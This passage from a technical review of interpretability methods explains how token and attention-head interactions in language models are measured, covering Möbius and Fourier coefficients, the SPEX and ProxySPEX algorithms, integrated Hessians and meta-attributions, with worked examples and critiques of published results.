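- No interaction involves more than $M$ tokens.
- The average output over all inputs with $m$ visible tokens, measured from the fully masked output, never falls as $m$ grows.
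- That average does not shrink too fast under masking. With $m'$ tokens visible it is at least $(m'/m)^p$ times the average with $m$ visible, for some constant $p$.

The number of order-$k$ interactions with strength at least $\tau$ then grows no faster than about $n^{p+\delta}/(\tau|\eta|)$, where $\delta$ is a correction term and $\eta$ is the share of the order-$k$ effects that remains after positive and negative ones cancel. If these effects cancel almost completely, the bound becomes very loose.

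To see how often this applies, Ren and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset, chose ten words in each and tested three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. The average output rose steadily with the number of visible words in 85% to 90% of sentences, and $p$ was around 0.9 to 1.5. They counted an interaction as salient if it was at least 5% as strong as the strongest one. On average, 29 to 51 of the 1,024 possible interactions were salient, well below the theoretical bounds of 184 to 293. Sentences that violated the condition on the average output had more salient interactions, 43 to 80, but still a small minority.

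The measured counts are better evidence for sparsity than the proof. Ren and colleagues set $M$ to 9 for inputs of ten words, so the limit on order excluded only the interaction among all ten words. The proof also would not cover "Never fails to impress", because its average score drops from 0 to −0.33 when one word becomes visible.

Ren and colleagues list several cases in which sparsity fails. A model that judges whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s needs all its inputs at once. An OR relation among many tokens becomes many AND interactions. Random noise in the output also destroys sparsity, because a coefficient for $k$ tokens combines $2^k$ outputs and so has $2^k$ times the noise variance of a single output. A six-word coefficient therefore has 16 times the noise variance of a two-word coefficient, which matters for several later findings about high-order interactions.

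### Choosing the split

Using AND and OR interactions together creates an ambiguity. There are now about twice as many coefficients as masked outputs, so infinitely many combinations match the model exactly. The method first has to divide the output into a part for each type,

$$v_{\text{and}}(T) = \tfrac12 v(T) + \gamma_T, \qquad v_{\text{or}}(T) = \tfrac12 v(T) - \gamma_T,$$

and any values of $\gamma_T$ will do. Researchers choose the ones that make the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients as small as possible, on the principle that the simplest explanation is the most faithful.

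Chen and colleagues found that this does not settle the matter. They explained the same BERT sentiment classifier on the same sentence twice, starting the optimisation from different values of $\gamma_T$, and kept the 100 strongest interactions of each type. The two sets overlapped by only 21%. (The quantity being minimised is convex, so the optimiser can't have been trapped in a poor local minimum. Either many splits are about equally simple or it stopped too early.)

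To address this, they explain several models trained for the same task and look for interactions that all the models share, reasoning that a shared interaction is less likely to be an accident of one model. This is a sensible way to find patterns that generalise. However, a model may well rely on an interaction that no other model has, and this method would leave it out even though it matters for understanding that model.

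### How stable interactions are when the prompt changes

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use AND and OR interactions to study why small formatting changes can alter a language model's answer. They took multiple-choice questions from two standard benchmarks and put each into five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. They treated the words of the question and the options as the tokens to mask, and always left the template visible.

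In one example, a model was asked which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched its answer from right to wrong. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, while the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

To score a whole model, Qin and colleagues rescale the interactions so that the strongest has size 1, keep those that exceed 0.1 under either template, and average

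$$\frac{|I - I'|}{\tfrac12\left(|I| + |I'|\right)},$$

where $I$ and $I'$ are an interaction's values under the two templates. The result is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if every interaction switches sign. Across 50 models it ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. For comparison, a score of 1.27 is what a model would get if every interaction kept its sign but grew or shrank by a factor of about 4.5. So even the steadiest model's interactions were very unstable.

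When changing the template changed the answer, about half of the salient interactions switched sign, and only 2.7% to 6.8% kept both their sign and roughly their size. Most were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. Qin and colleagues interpret this as a weakness that tests of the final answer do not detect. The score does track the results of such tests, since models with lower scores also answered more consistently.

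Sensitivity was lower with instruction tuning, more parameters, worked examples in the prompt, and a dense architecture rather than a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. In all four cases, the improvement was largest for interactions involving up to a third of the words. Interactions involving more than two thirds of the words were the least stable and hardly improved.

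Part of that contrast between orders may be arithmetic. High-order coefficients combine more masked outputs than low-order ones, so they would vary more even if a new template changed every output by only a small random amount. Coefficients can also change while the answer stays the same, because only one of the $2^n$ inputs is the real question. The others are fragments that no user would send, and a model could respond erratically to them and still answer the question reliably.

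### Interactions shared between models

If interactions reflect something real about how models predict text, we might expect separately trained models to share them. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared 15 models, from BERT-Large to Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, on financial texts and Wikipedia articles. For each prompt they picked ten meaningful words at random, and for each pair of models they chose a next token that scored highly in both. They counted an interaction as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign.

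Depending on the model, there were 2 to 22 shared interactions per prediction and 58 to 78 that were not shared. The shared ones were stronger on average and tended to involve fewer words. The others largely cancelled one another out. Lou and colleagues summarise the overlap as

$$\kappa = \frac{|v_{\text{shared}}|}{|v_{\text{shared}}| + |v_{\text{non-shared}}|},$$

where each $v$ is the sum of the effects in that group. Among the more advanced models $\kappa$ was 61% to 77%, including pairs from different families, and it was lower for older models such as BERT-Large and Falcon-7B. They suggest that advanced models may be converging on a common set of patterns.

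The percentages make the agreement look greater than it is, because $\kappa$ compares sums in which opposite effects have cancelled. If the shared effects add up to 3 and the others are +10 and −9, then $\kappa$ is 75%, although the non-shared effects have more than six times the total strength. Some overlap would also occur by chance, particularly at low orders. Ten words form 45 pairs but 252 sets of five, so two random selections of ten pairs would share about two, while two random selections of ten sets of five would usually share none. Lou and colleagues compare shared interactions with non-shared ones, but not with the overlap expected by chance. They also fit the AND-OR split by the method of Chen and colleagues, which was designed to find shared interactions, so the fitting may account for some of the agreement. The difference between newer and older models is harder to explain in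 these ways and is the more interesting result.

### Are these the model's own inference patterns?

Papers in this programme regularly call interactions a model's "primitive inference patterns". *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) takes this idea furthest, using interactions to judge whether a model reaches legal verdicts for good reasons. In one case, Andy chases someone with an axe, and Bob separately kills someone with a shovel. Sixteen legal experts and volunteers marked which phrases were relevant to the charge against Andy and which were forbidden, meaning that they should not influence the verdict on him, such as "with a shovel". An AND interaction counts as unreliable if it contains any forbidden phrase or no relevant one. The paper reports that over half of the interactions were unreasonable or incorrect justifications, even when the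 verdict was right.

A model that handled the full case perfectly could get the same result. Suppose "with a shovel" raises the score for assault by 2 when the other phrases are hidden, because nothing then indicates whose shovel it was. Once a second phrase makes that clear, "with a shovel" has no effect. The Möbius coefficients are then 2 for the shovel phrase alone and −2 for the two phrases together. Both coefficients count as unreliable because each involves a forbidden phrase. But they cancel in the full text, so hiding the shovel phrase there doesn't change the score.

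There are better arguments for taking interactions seriously. Qin and colleagues found that the strongest 3% to 5% of them reproduce a model's outputs on all masked inputs with little error, which no theorem guarantees for an arbitrary function. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to imitate larger ones and found that penalising interactions that involve at least a third of the words improved the small models' answers in most settings. The penalty may have worked only by making the models' behaviour on incomplete inputs smoother, but the improvement suggests that the coefficients measure something relevant to performance.

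Other results from the programme suggest that not every salient interaction is a step in the model's reasoning. In *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pruned two image classifiers. Accuracy stayed at about 92%, while interactions of order four and above lost about 70% of their strength. The researchers describe these interactions as noise-like. If they are right, as seems plausible, an interaction can be strong yet unnecessary to the model. Chen and colleagues likewise write that the matching theorem is "still not the ultimate guarantee" of faithfulness.

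The more basic objection is that the coefficients depend only on outputs. Two models that gave the same outputs on all masked inputs would have identical Möbius coefficients, even if one combined "never" and "fails" in an early attention head and the other did so in its last MLP. An interaction therefore describes the model's input-output behavior. Determining which components produce it, and whether they handle the words as a unit, requires examining the network's internals.

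The coefficients also depend on the method used to hide words. In the invented example, "fails to impress" scores −1 with "never" hidden. If a different way of hiding "never" lowered this score to −3 and left the others unchanged, the coefficient for "fails" and "impress" would change from −1 to −3, and the one for all three words from 4 to 6, even though the model and the sentence are the same. Researchers in this programme have used mask tokens, fixed baseline vectors and trained baseline vectors. Qin and colleagues argue that a mask token removes a word's meaning without creating an unnatural input, but left-to-right models, unlike BERT, do not normally learn to fill in masked words. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that even the formal properties of the Shapley-Taylor index depend on this choice. A feature the model never uses is sure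 to get zero if the replacements for hidden features do not depend on the visible ones, but not if they are drawn to fit the visible ones.

Finally, each set of coefficients covers only the words a researcher chose to mask. Lou and colleagues mask ten words per prompt, which already requires 1,024 masked inputs for each model, and leave the rest of the prompt visible. If the visible text contains a negation, its effect is included in every coefficient, but no coefficient measures it separately.

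## Finding important combinations in long inputs

Testing every combination of masked words in a 100-word review would take about $10^{30}$ runs of the model, because the number of combinations doubles with each extra word. Restricting the search to small groups reduces this number, but the number of groups of size $d$ still grows roughly as $n^d$, where $n$ is the number of words. A hundred words form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million groups of five. Indices such as Faith-Shap need a coefficient for every group up to the chosen size. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) reports that benchmarks for such indices had stopped at about 20 inputs.

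Researchers can reduce $n$ by masking phrases or sentences instead of single words. They can also exploit sparsity. If only a few combinations matter, as Ren and colleagues found for samples of ten words, an algorithm might find them without listing the rest. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) mentions one that finds $K$ salient Möbius coefficients in time proportional to $nK \log n$. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm of this kind, which some of them helped develop, fails in practice because Möbius coefficients amplify small fluctuations in the output. They switched to a different set of coefficients.

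### Writing the output in terms of parity

As before, $v(S)$ is the output when only the tokens in $S$ are visible. Its Fourier form is

$$v(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T), \qquad F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S).$$

The sign is positive if an even number of the tokens in $T$ are visible and negative otherwise. In the invented example "never fails to impress", the eight signed scores for "never fails" add up to 12, so the coefficient is 12/8 = 1.5.

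These coefficients are closely related to the Banzhaf interaction index, which averages the joint effect of $T$ over all possible sets of other visible tokens, with equal weight for each set. There are $2^{n-|T|}$ such sets, so

$$I(T) = \frac{1}{2^{n-|T|}} \sum_S (-1)^{|T|-|S \cap T|}\, v(S) = (-2)^{|T|} F(T).$$

For "never fails" this gives 4 × 1.5 = 6, the average of the pair's joint effects with "impress" hidden (4) and visible (8). The Shapley interaction index was also 6, but with more words the two indices generally differ, because the Shapley index weights each number of visible tokens equally. The full list of Fourier coefficients contains the same information as the masked outputs, so researchers can convert it into Möbius coefficients or any of the other indices.

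Averaging makes Fourier coefficients robust to noise. A pair's Möbius coefficient has four times the noise variance of a single output, however long the text is, but for a ten-word text, the pair's Banzhaf interaction has 1/64 of a single output's noise variance.

The disadvantage of the Banzhaf interaction is that it averages over badly damaged texts. Nearly all the possible masks for a 1,000-word text hide between 450 and 550 of its words. The Banzhaf interaction therefore describes a combination's effect when about half of the other words are missing, which may differ from its effect in the intact text.

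### How SPEX locates the large coefficients

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) assumes that nearly all Fourier coefficients are close to zero and that the large ones belong to small sets of tokens. It chooses its masks so that it can identify these sets from the model's outputs.

The first step is to use far fewer runs than there are coefficients. Suppose a researcher runs the classifier on only four versions of "never fails to impress": with all three words hidden, with "never" and "impress" visible, with "fails" and "impress", and with "never" and "fails". One way to combine the four scores is

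$$\tfrac14\big[v(\varnothing) - v(NI) - v(FI) + v(NF)\big] = \tfrac14(0 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.75.$$

This is the sum of two Fourier coefficients, 1.5 for "never fails" and −0.75 for "impress", which are said to collide. Three other combinations of the same scores each contain two of the other six coefficients. For a real text, SPEX typically uses a set of $2^8 = 256$ masks, which sorts all the coefficients into 256 sums. An enormous number of coefficients collide in each sum, but that does little harm if all except one are close to zero.

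To find which set of words a large coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats all the masks with the visibility of certain words reversed. This changes the sign of $F(T)$ if $T$ contains an odd number of the reversed words, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If "never fails" were the only large coefficient in its sum, reversing "never" would change the sum from 1.5 to −1.5, which would show that the set includes "never". In the example, the sum instead goes from 0.75 to −2.25. A single coefficient would have kept the same magnitude, so this sum must contain at least two coefficients.

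Reversing the words one at a time would take $n$ repetitions, but a code needs fewer. To identify one word out of eight in three repetitions, a researcher can number the words from 0 to 7 in binary and reverse all the words that have a 1 in the first digit, then the second, then the third. SPEX uses a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications, which extends this idea to sets of several words and works even when some signs are wrong. It needs about $t \log n$ repetitions and always finds the set if the number of words in it plus the number of wrong signs is at most $t$. Kang and colleagues chose $t = 5$ because most large coefficients involve fewer than five inputs.

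A procedure called message passing resolves many of the remaining collisions. SPEX uses $C = 3$ independent sets of masks, so two coefficients that collide in one set will usually be separate in another. When SPEX decodes a coefficient in one set, it subtracts that coefficient from the sums in all three. If this leaves another coefficient alone in its sum, SPEX can decode that one too. It repeats these steps until it finds no new coefficients.

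The number of model runs is about $C\, 2^b\, t \log n$, where $2^b$ is the number of masks in a set. With $b = 8$, SPEX needs 21,504 runs for an input of 12 to 36 words and 43,008 for one of about 1,000 to 2,000. The number of runs therefore grows slowly with input length, but it is high even for a short sentence.

### How well SPEX predicts masked outputs

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with a DistilBERT classifier, and on two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. DROP questions require operations such as counting and sorting over a paragraph, while HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They masked single words in the reviews and in DROP, and whole sentences in HotpotQA. For the question-answering tasks, they measured the probability the model assigned to its original answer.

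They measured faithfulness by the $R^2$ of the recovered coefficients' predictions of the outputs for 10,000 new random masks per text. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average output. The table compares SPEX with the better of two additive methods, which give each input one number, and with Faith-Banzhaf, which fits a coefficient for every pair.

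| Input | SPEX | Best additive method | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | too costly |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | too costly |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too costly |

The paper summarises the advantage over additive methods on long inputs as up to 20%. It varies a lot, and on the reviews it shrinks as they get longer. Where fitting all pairs was feasible, it did almost as well as SPEX or slightly better, so pairs seem to account for most of the gain. (Shapley values, used as an additive formula, often had an $R^2$ below zero. They are designed to divide up the output for the full text, not to predict the output for masked texts.)

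For the longest reviews, SPEX recovered an average of 82 coefficients, fewer than one for every ten words. These explain 71% of the variance. The remaining 29% may come from many weak effects that the algorithm can't decode, so coefficients it didn't recover may also matter.

In HotpotQA, people marked the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions in each example and calculated what share of their sentences people had marked. SPEX scored higher than third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf at every number of runs. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction was exactly the three marked sentences. This agreement is encouraging, but the marked sentences are the ones a person would need, and a model could reach the same answer from others.

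SPEX needs only a model's outputs, so it works on models whose internals are not public. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading *away* from the five people on the track, and pulling the lever may cause you physical strain because you haven't stretched. Asked to judge the statement "You should not pull the lever", the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. One of the interactions that pushed it towards this answer combined both occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever". The researchers suggest that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

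Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, also tested on the puzzle, was right only 11.8% of the time. SPEX assigned negative effects to many words in the final sentence about stretching, although that sentence should make the right answer more obvious. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. This is a useful check because it tests the explanation on an intact, readable prompt rather than another randomly masked one.

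### Using trees to reduce the number of runs

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by using a second regularity, called hierarchy: when a set of inputs has a large Fourier coefficient, its subsets usually do too.

To measure hierarchy, they list the sets of inputs with the $k$ largest coefficients. They then remove one input at a time from each set and calculate how often the smaller set is also on the list. The average was above 80% for every $k$ they tried, on samples from a review-classification task and an image-captioning task.

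That figure overstates how often large interactions build on smaller ones. Removing the only word from a one-word set leaves the empty set, whose coefficient is the average output and will usually be on the list, so one-word sets tend to score 100%. In an example from Butler and colleagues, the list contains the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. It scores 7/8, although its only pair scores 1/2. However, a stricter measure, which requires every subset of a set to be on the list, also remained high.

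Hierarchy is also partly a product of the Fourier form. Suppose "raining cats and dogs" raises an output by 16 when all four words are visible and has no effect otherwise. In Möbius form, the full set has a coefficient of 16 and all smaller sets have zero. In Fourier form, there are 16 coefficients of size 1, one for every subset of the four words, including the empty one. The Fourier coefficients are perfectly hierarchical even though no smaller group of words has any effect. Hierarchy in the Fourier coefficients is therefore weak evidence that models build large combinations out of smaller ones, but it is still useful for finding the coefficients.

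ProxySPEX works in four steps:

1. Hide a random selection of words, run the language model, and repeat this for many selections.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are small decision trees added one after another, each of which corrects the remaining errors of the previous ones.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest.
4. Refit those coefficients to the recorded outputs if this improves predictions on held-out masks.

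A decision tree splits the masks by whether one word is visible, then splits each group by another word, and so on. At every split it picks the word that reduces the error most, so it can find a combination easily if some of the words in it also matter individually. The third step is exact. If a tree splits on word $i$, and its two branches predict $L$ when the word is hidden and $R$ when it is visible, its prediction is

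$$\frac{L + R}{2} \pm \frac{L - R}{2},$$

with a plus sign if the word is hidden and a minus sign if it is visible. Applying this from the leaves upwards gives the coefficients of the whole tree.

On the review and image-captioning tasks, ProxySPEX matched the $R^2$ of SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs and in about a third to a fifth of the time. About 200 of the coefficients from the trees predicted masked outputs as well as the full set. Butler and colleagues also compared ProxySPEX with the LASSO, a sparse additive model, on reviews of 256 to 512 words and three other datasets. ProxySPEX kept improving with more runs after the LASSO had stopped. ProxySPEX was also better at identifying words whose removal changes the output.

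Trees do poorly when a set of inputs has a large coefficient but none of its smaller subsets do. Butler and colleagues confirmed this with an artificial function made only of ten random five-input sets. In such a function, no single input changes the average output, so the tree has no good first split. Stacked negations might cause this problem in language. If each additional "not" reverses a verdict, the verdict depends on whether the number of visible negations is odd or even, and a single "not" has no effect on average.

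### Interactions between attention heads

The same procedure works for switching off attention heads instead of words. Butler and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, on multiple-choice questions about US history. They studied three groups of 96 heads, from layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32. For each group, they set random subsets of heads to zero 5,000 times and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 questions, which took about two and a half hours on one GPU.

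They then used the fitted coefficients to choose which heads to keep. On the 111 remaining questions, models pruned this way were more accurate than models pruned with the LASSO or with the best of 5,000 random subsets. This result held in all three groups of layers and suggests that the interactions carry information about the heads that individual scores don't capture.

Interactions made up a larger share of the total squared coefficients in deeper layers, and most of the increase came from interactions between heads in the same layer. Part of the within-layer share may come from the experiment's design, because after removing heads, the researchers scaled up the layer's remaining output to compensate. The effect of each head therefore depended on how many others in its layer were still active. The researchers did this scaling in every layer, so it doesn't readily explain the increase with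 depth. The experiment covered only three groups of layers and one subject, which is a narrow basis for a general claim.

### Correcting the trees

ProxySPEX reports the interactions of the fitted trees, which may differ from those of the language model. Its Fourier step can also produce up to about $4^d$ coefficients for a tree of depth $d$, so it has to discard many. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a method called ProxySHAP.

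They avoid the Fourier step by adding up the contributions of the leaves, which are the end points of a tree. A mask reaches a given leaf only if certain words $R$ are visible and certain others $L$ are hidden. If the leaf's prediction is $c$, its contribution to the Banzhaf interaction of a set $S$ is

$$c\,\frac{(-1)^{|S \cap L|}}{2^{|L|+|R|-|S|}}$$

when all the words in $S$ appear in $L$ or $R$, and zero otherwise. For example, take a leaf that predicts 2 when "never" and "fails" are visible and "boring" is hidden. Its contribution to the pair "never fails" is 2/2 = 1. This is correct, because the joint effect is 2 with "boring" hidden and 0 with it visible. Similar formulas cover the Shapley interaction index and several others. The time per interaction grows only in proportion to the size of the trees. In most tests this was faster than the Fourier route, sometimes by a factor of more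 than 10,000.

To correct for the difference between the trees and the model, ProxySHAP uses the fact that these indices are additive. With $\hat v$ for the trees' predictions,

$$I_v(S) = I_{\hat v}(S) + I_{v - \hat v}(S).$$

The first term is exact, and ProxySHAP estimates the second from the trees' errors on the masks already run. If the researcher could run every possible mask, the result would equal the model's true interaction.

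With fewer runs, the correction can make the estimates worse. Thies and colleagues prove that for Shapley interactions among $k \geq 2$ inputs, the variance of this type of estimate can grow in proportion to $n^{k-1}/m$, where $n$ is the total number of inputs and $m$ is the number of runs. For triples in a 1,000-word text, $n^{k-1}$ is a million, so $m$ would have to be far larger than a million. In their experiments, the correction helped with pairs in datasets of up to 90 features if there were enough runs, but it hurt with triples above 30 features. They recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, so for long texts researchers will usually have to rely on the trees alone.

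Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP generally had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method, often by orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ sometimes did better on pairs when there were about 30 features and many runs. These results are little evidence about long texts, because most of the datasets are tables and the only pure-text dataset has film reviews with 14 maskable units. For tables with more than 25 features, the model under study was a set of boosted trees, which allowed Thies and colleagues to calculate the true interactions but may have favoured a tree-based method. They acknowledge this bias and note that ProxySHAP kept its advantage on other kinds of model. They also ran ProxySPEX with default tree settings, whereas Butler and colleagues tune the trees for each input.

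### Several descriptions of the same outputs

A few interactions can match a language model's outputs on exponentially many masked inputs, but this doesn't demonstrate that they are faithful to the model's inference patterns, as Lou and colleagues argue it does. The methods for long inputs can represent the effect of "raining cats and dogs" as one Möbius coefficient, 16 Fourier coefficients or a single path through a decision tree. All three descriptions are short and predict every masked output perfectly, but they can't all be how the model combines the words, and a Transformer contains no decision trees.

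Butler and colleagues claim only that ProxySPEX identifies which combinations of inputs matter. They see this as preparation for separate work on how the model computes with those combinations. A researcher who knows that "trolley", "pulling" and "lever" act together has a specific effect to trace through the attention heads and MLPs, and does not have to search the whole network for interactions of any kind.

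## Measuring joint effects with gradients and attributions of attributions

Masking methods find joint effects by running a model on thousands of partly masked texts. Other methods use the model's derivatives. A second derivative measures how fast the gradient for one input changes as another input changes. Second-order methods measure how one token changes another token's contribution, such as how "not" reverses the effect of "good".

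### Integrated gradients applied twice

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, describe a network that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is on. When both are on, the output is 0, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each input an attribution of 0. The attributions are the same when both inputs are off, so they don't show that two positive effects have cancelled.

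Their solution is to treat the attribution of input $i$ as a function of all the inputs, and to apply integrated gradients to that function. They call the result integrated Hessians, after the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. For two different inputs,

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x_i')(x_j - x_j') \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta,$$

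where $x'$ is the baseline. When $i = j$ there is an extra term with the first derivative. For each input $i$, the values $\Gamma_{ij}$ add up to its integrated-gradients attribution, and all the values together add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. In smooth networks $\Gamma_{ij}$ always equals $\Gamma_{ji}$. For the network with two inputs, the pair gets a negative value when both are on, which separates this case from the one where both are off.

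Janizek and colleagues used the method to compare two sentiment classifiers on "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT was 98.2% confident that the sentence was positive, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler convolutional network was 97.6% confident that it was negative, and it had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". In another sentence, several negative adjectives described the same film and interacted positively with one another. The researchers explain that each further adjective matters less once the verdict is clear. (An output that levels off, as a probability does, could produce the same pattern without any special treatment of adjectives.)

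This method fails on networks that use ReLU, the function $\max(0, z)$ in the original Transformer's MLPs. ReLU's graph is two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the bend, where it is undefined. The unit $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ outputs 1 only when both of its signals are present, yet a program that adds up second derivatives along the path gets only zeros and misses the interaction. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with SoftPlus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$, a smooth curve that approaches ReLU as the constant $\beta$ grows. This doesn't require retraining the network. BERT and many later models use the GELU activation function, which is already smooth.

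Smoothing reveals the interaction but understates its size. With a very sharp SoftPlus and both signals equal to 1, integrated Hessians assigns about 0.17 to the unit's pair of signals in each direction and about 0.33 to each single signal. These four values add up to the correct output of 1, but the single-signal values should be 0 because neither signal has any effect alone.

### Comparing two texts

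Second derivatives are more naturally suited to models that measure how similar two texts are. Such a model turns each text into a vector with $h$ entries and takes the dot product, which multiplies each entry of one vector by the matching entry of the other. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) uses this structure in a method called BiLRP, which was first applied to images. BiLRP runs layer-wise relevance propagation for every entry $m$ of both vectors and scores a pair of inputs by $\sum_m R_{im} R'_{i'm}$, where $R_{im}$ is the relevance of input $i$ for entry $m$ and $R'_{i'm}$ is the same quantity for input $i'$ on the other side. Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, adapted it to Transformers, where it takes $2h$ backward passes per pair of texts. They tested it on a BERT model trained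 to count the nouns that two sentences share, so they knew which pairs of words should matter. BiLRP's scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the correct pairs, compared with 0.62 for plain second derivatives and 0.67 for a direct comparison of token embeddings. A related method, integrated Jacobians, has the same product form but gets its factors by integrating over interpolated inputs, as *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) explains. All these scores link a word in one text to a word in the other, so they do not give the joint effect of "not" and "good" within a single text.

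### The Metagame

Integrated Hessians gives credit to single inputs for effects that need two because it varies both inputs together. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, avoid this by keeping one token fixed. Their framework works with any attribution method that can run on masked inputs:

1. Choose a token $i$ and keep it visible throughout.
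2. Mask the other tokens in different combinations, and each time record the attribution of $i$ instead of the model's output.
3. Treat these attributions as the scores in a game among the other tokens, and calculate the Shapley value of each token $j$.

The Shapley value of $j$ in this game is the meta-attribution $\varphi_{j \to i}$, the influence of token $j$ on the attribution of token $i$. With $\phi_i(S)$ for the attribution of $i$ when only the tokens in $S$ are visible, and $d$ for the number of tokens,

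$$\varphi_{j\to i} = \sum_{S \subseteq [d]\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{\phi_i(S \cup \{i, j\}) - \phi_i(S \cup \{i\})}{(d-1)\binom{d-2}{|S|}}, \qquad \varphi_{i \to i} = \phi_i(\{i\}).$$

The second quantity is the pure effect of $i$, which is its attribution when every other token is masked.

Baniecki and colleagues illustrate the framework with the function $f = x_1 + x_1 x_2^2$. With $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero for both, $f = 2 + 18 = 20$. The 2 comes from $x_1$ alone and the 18 comes from both inputs together, while $x_2$ alone contributes nothing.

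The attribution method here is integrated gradients. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $1 + x_2^2$. Along the path it equals $1 + 9\alpha^2$, which averages 4, so the attribution to $x_1$ is 2 × 4 = 8. The gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $2x_1x_2$. Along the path it equals $12\alpha^2$, which also averages 4, so the attribution to $x_2$ is 3 × 4 = 12.

Next, we mask one input at a time. With $x_2$ masked, the function is just $x_1$, and the attribution of $x_1$ falls from 8 to 2. The pure effect of $x_1$ is therefore 2, and the drop of 6 is the influence of $x_2$ on its attribution. With $x_1$ masked, the function is always 0, and the attribution of $x_2$ falls from 12 to 0. The pure effect of $x_2$ is therefore 0, and the influence of $x_1$ on its attribution is 12. The table compares these values, labelled Meta-IG, with integrated Hessians and with a Metagame built on Shapley values.

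| | Integrated Hessians | Meta-IG | Meta-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ alone | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| $x_2$ alone | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Influence of $x_2$ on the attribution of $x_1$ | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Influence of $x_1$ on the attribution of $x_2$ | 4 | 12 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Integrated Hessians wrongly credits part of a joint effect to single inputs because it applies integrated gradients twice, dividing the effect each time. Integrated gradients divides $x_1x_2^2$ between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the ratio 1 to 2, since $x_2$ is squared. If the product is 18, the first application gives 6 to $x_1$ and 12 to $x_2$. The second divides the 6 into 2 for $x_1$ and 4 for $x_2$, and the 12 into 4 for $x_1$ and 8 for $x_2$. The method then credits 2 to $x_1$ alone and 8 to $x_2$ alone, which is 10 of the 18.

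A token's meta-attributions, which are its pure effect and the influences of all other tokens on it, add up to its original attribution. In the example, 2 + 6 = 8 and 0 + 12 = 12. This follows from the efficiency of the Shapley value, so it holds for any attribution method. All the meta-attributions together add up to the model's output only if the original attributions do. For instance, multiplying each input by its gradient gives attributions of 20 and 36. The Metagame decomposes these faithfully, so the total is 56, while the model's output is 20.

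### What the direction means

Meta-IG assigns 12 to the influence of $x_1$ on $x_2$ and 6 to the influence of $x_2$ on $x_1$. The function contains only one joint effect, of size 18, which the Shapley version divides equally. The unequal split comes from how integrated gradients divides credit for a square, so the direction of an influence in the Metagame depends on both the model and the attribution method.

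One token's influence on another's attribution also does not show which way information moves between them. In a left-to-right model, "not" cannot receive information from a later "good", but "good" may still have a large influence on the attribution of "not", because the effect of "not" on the output depends on whether "good" follows.

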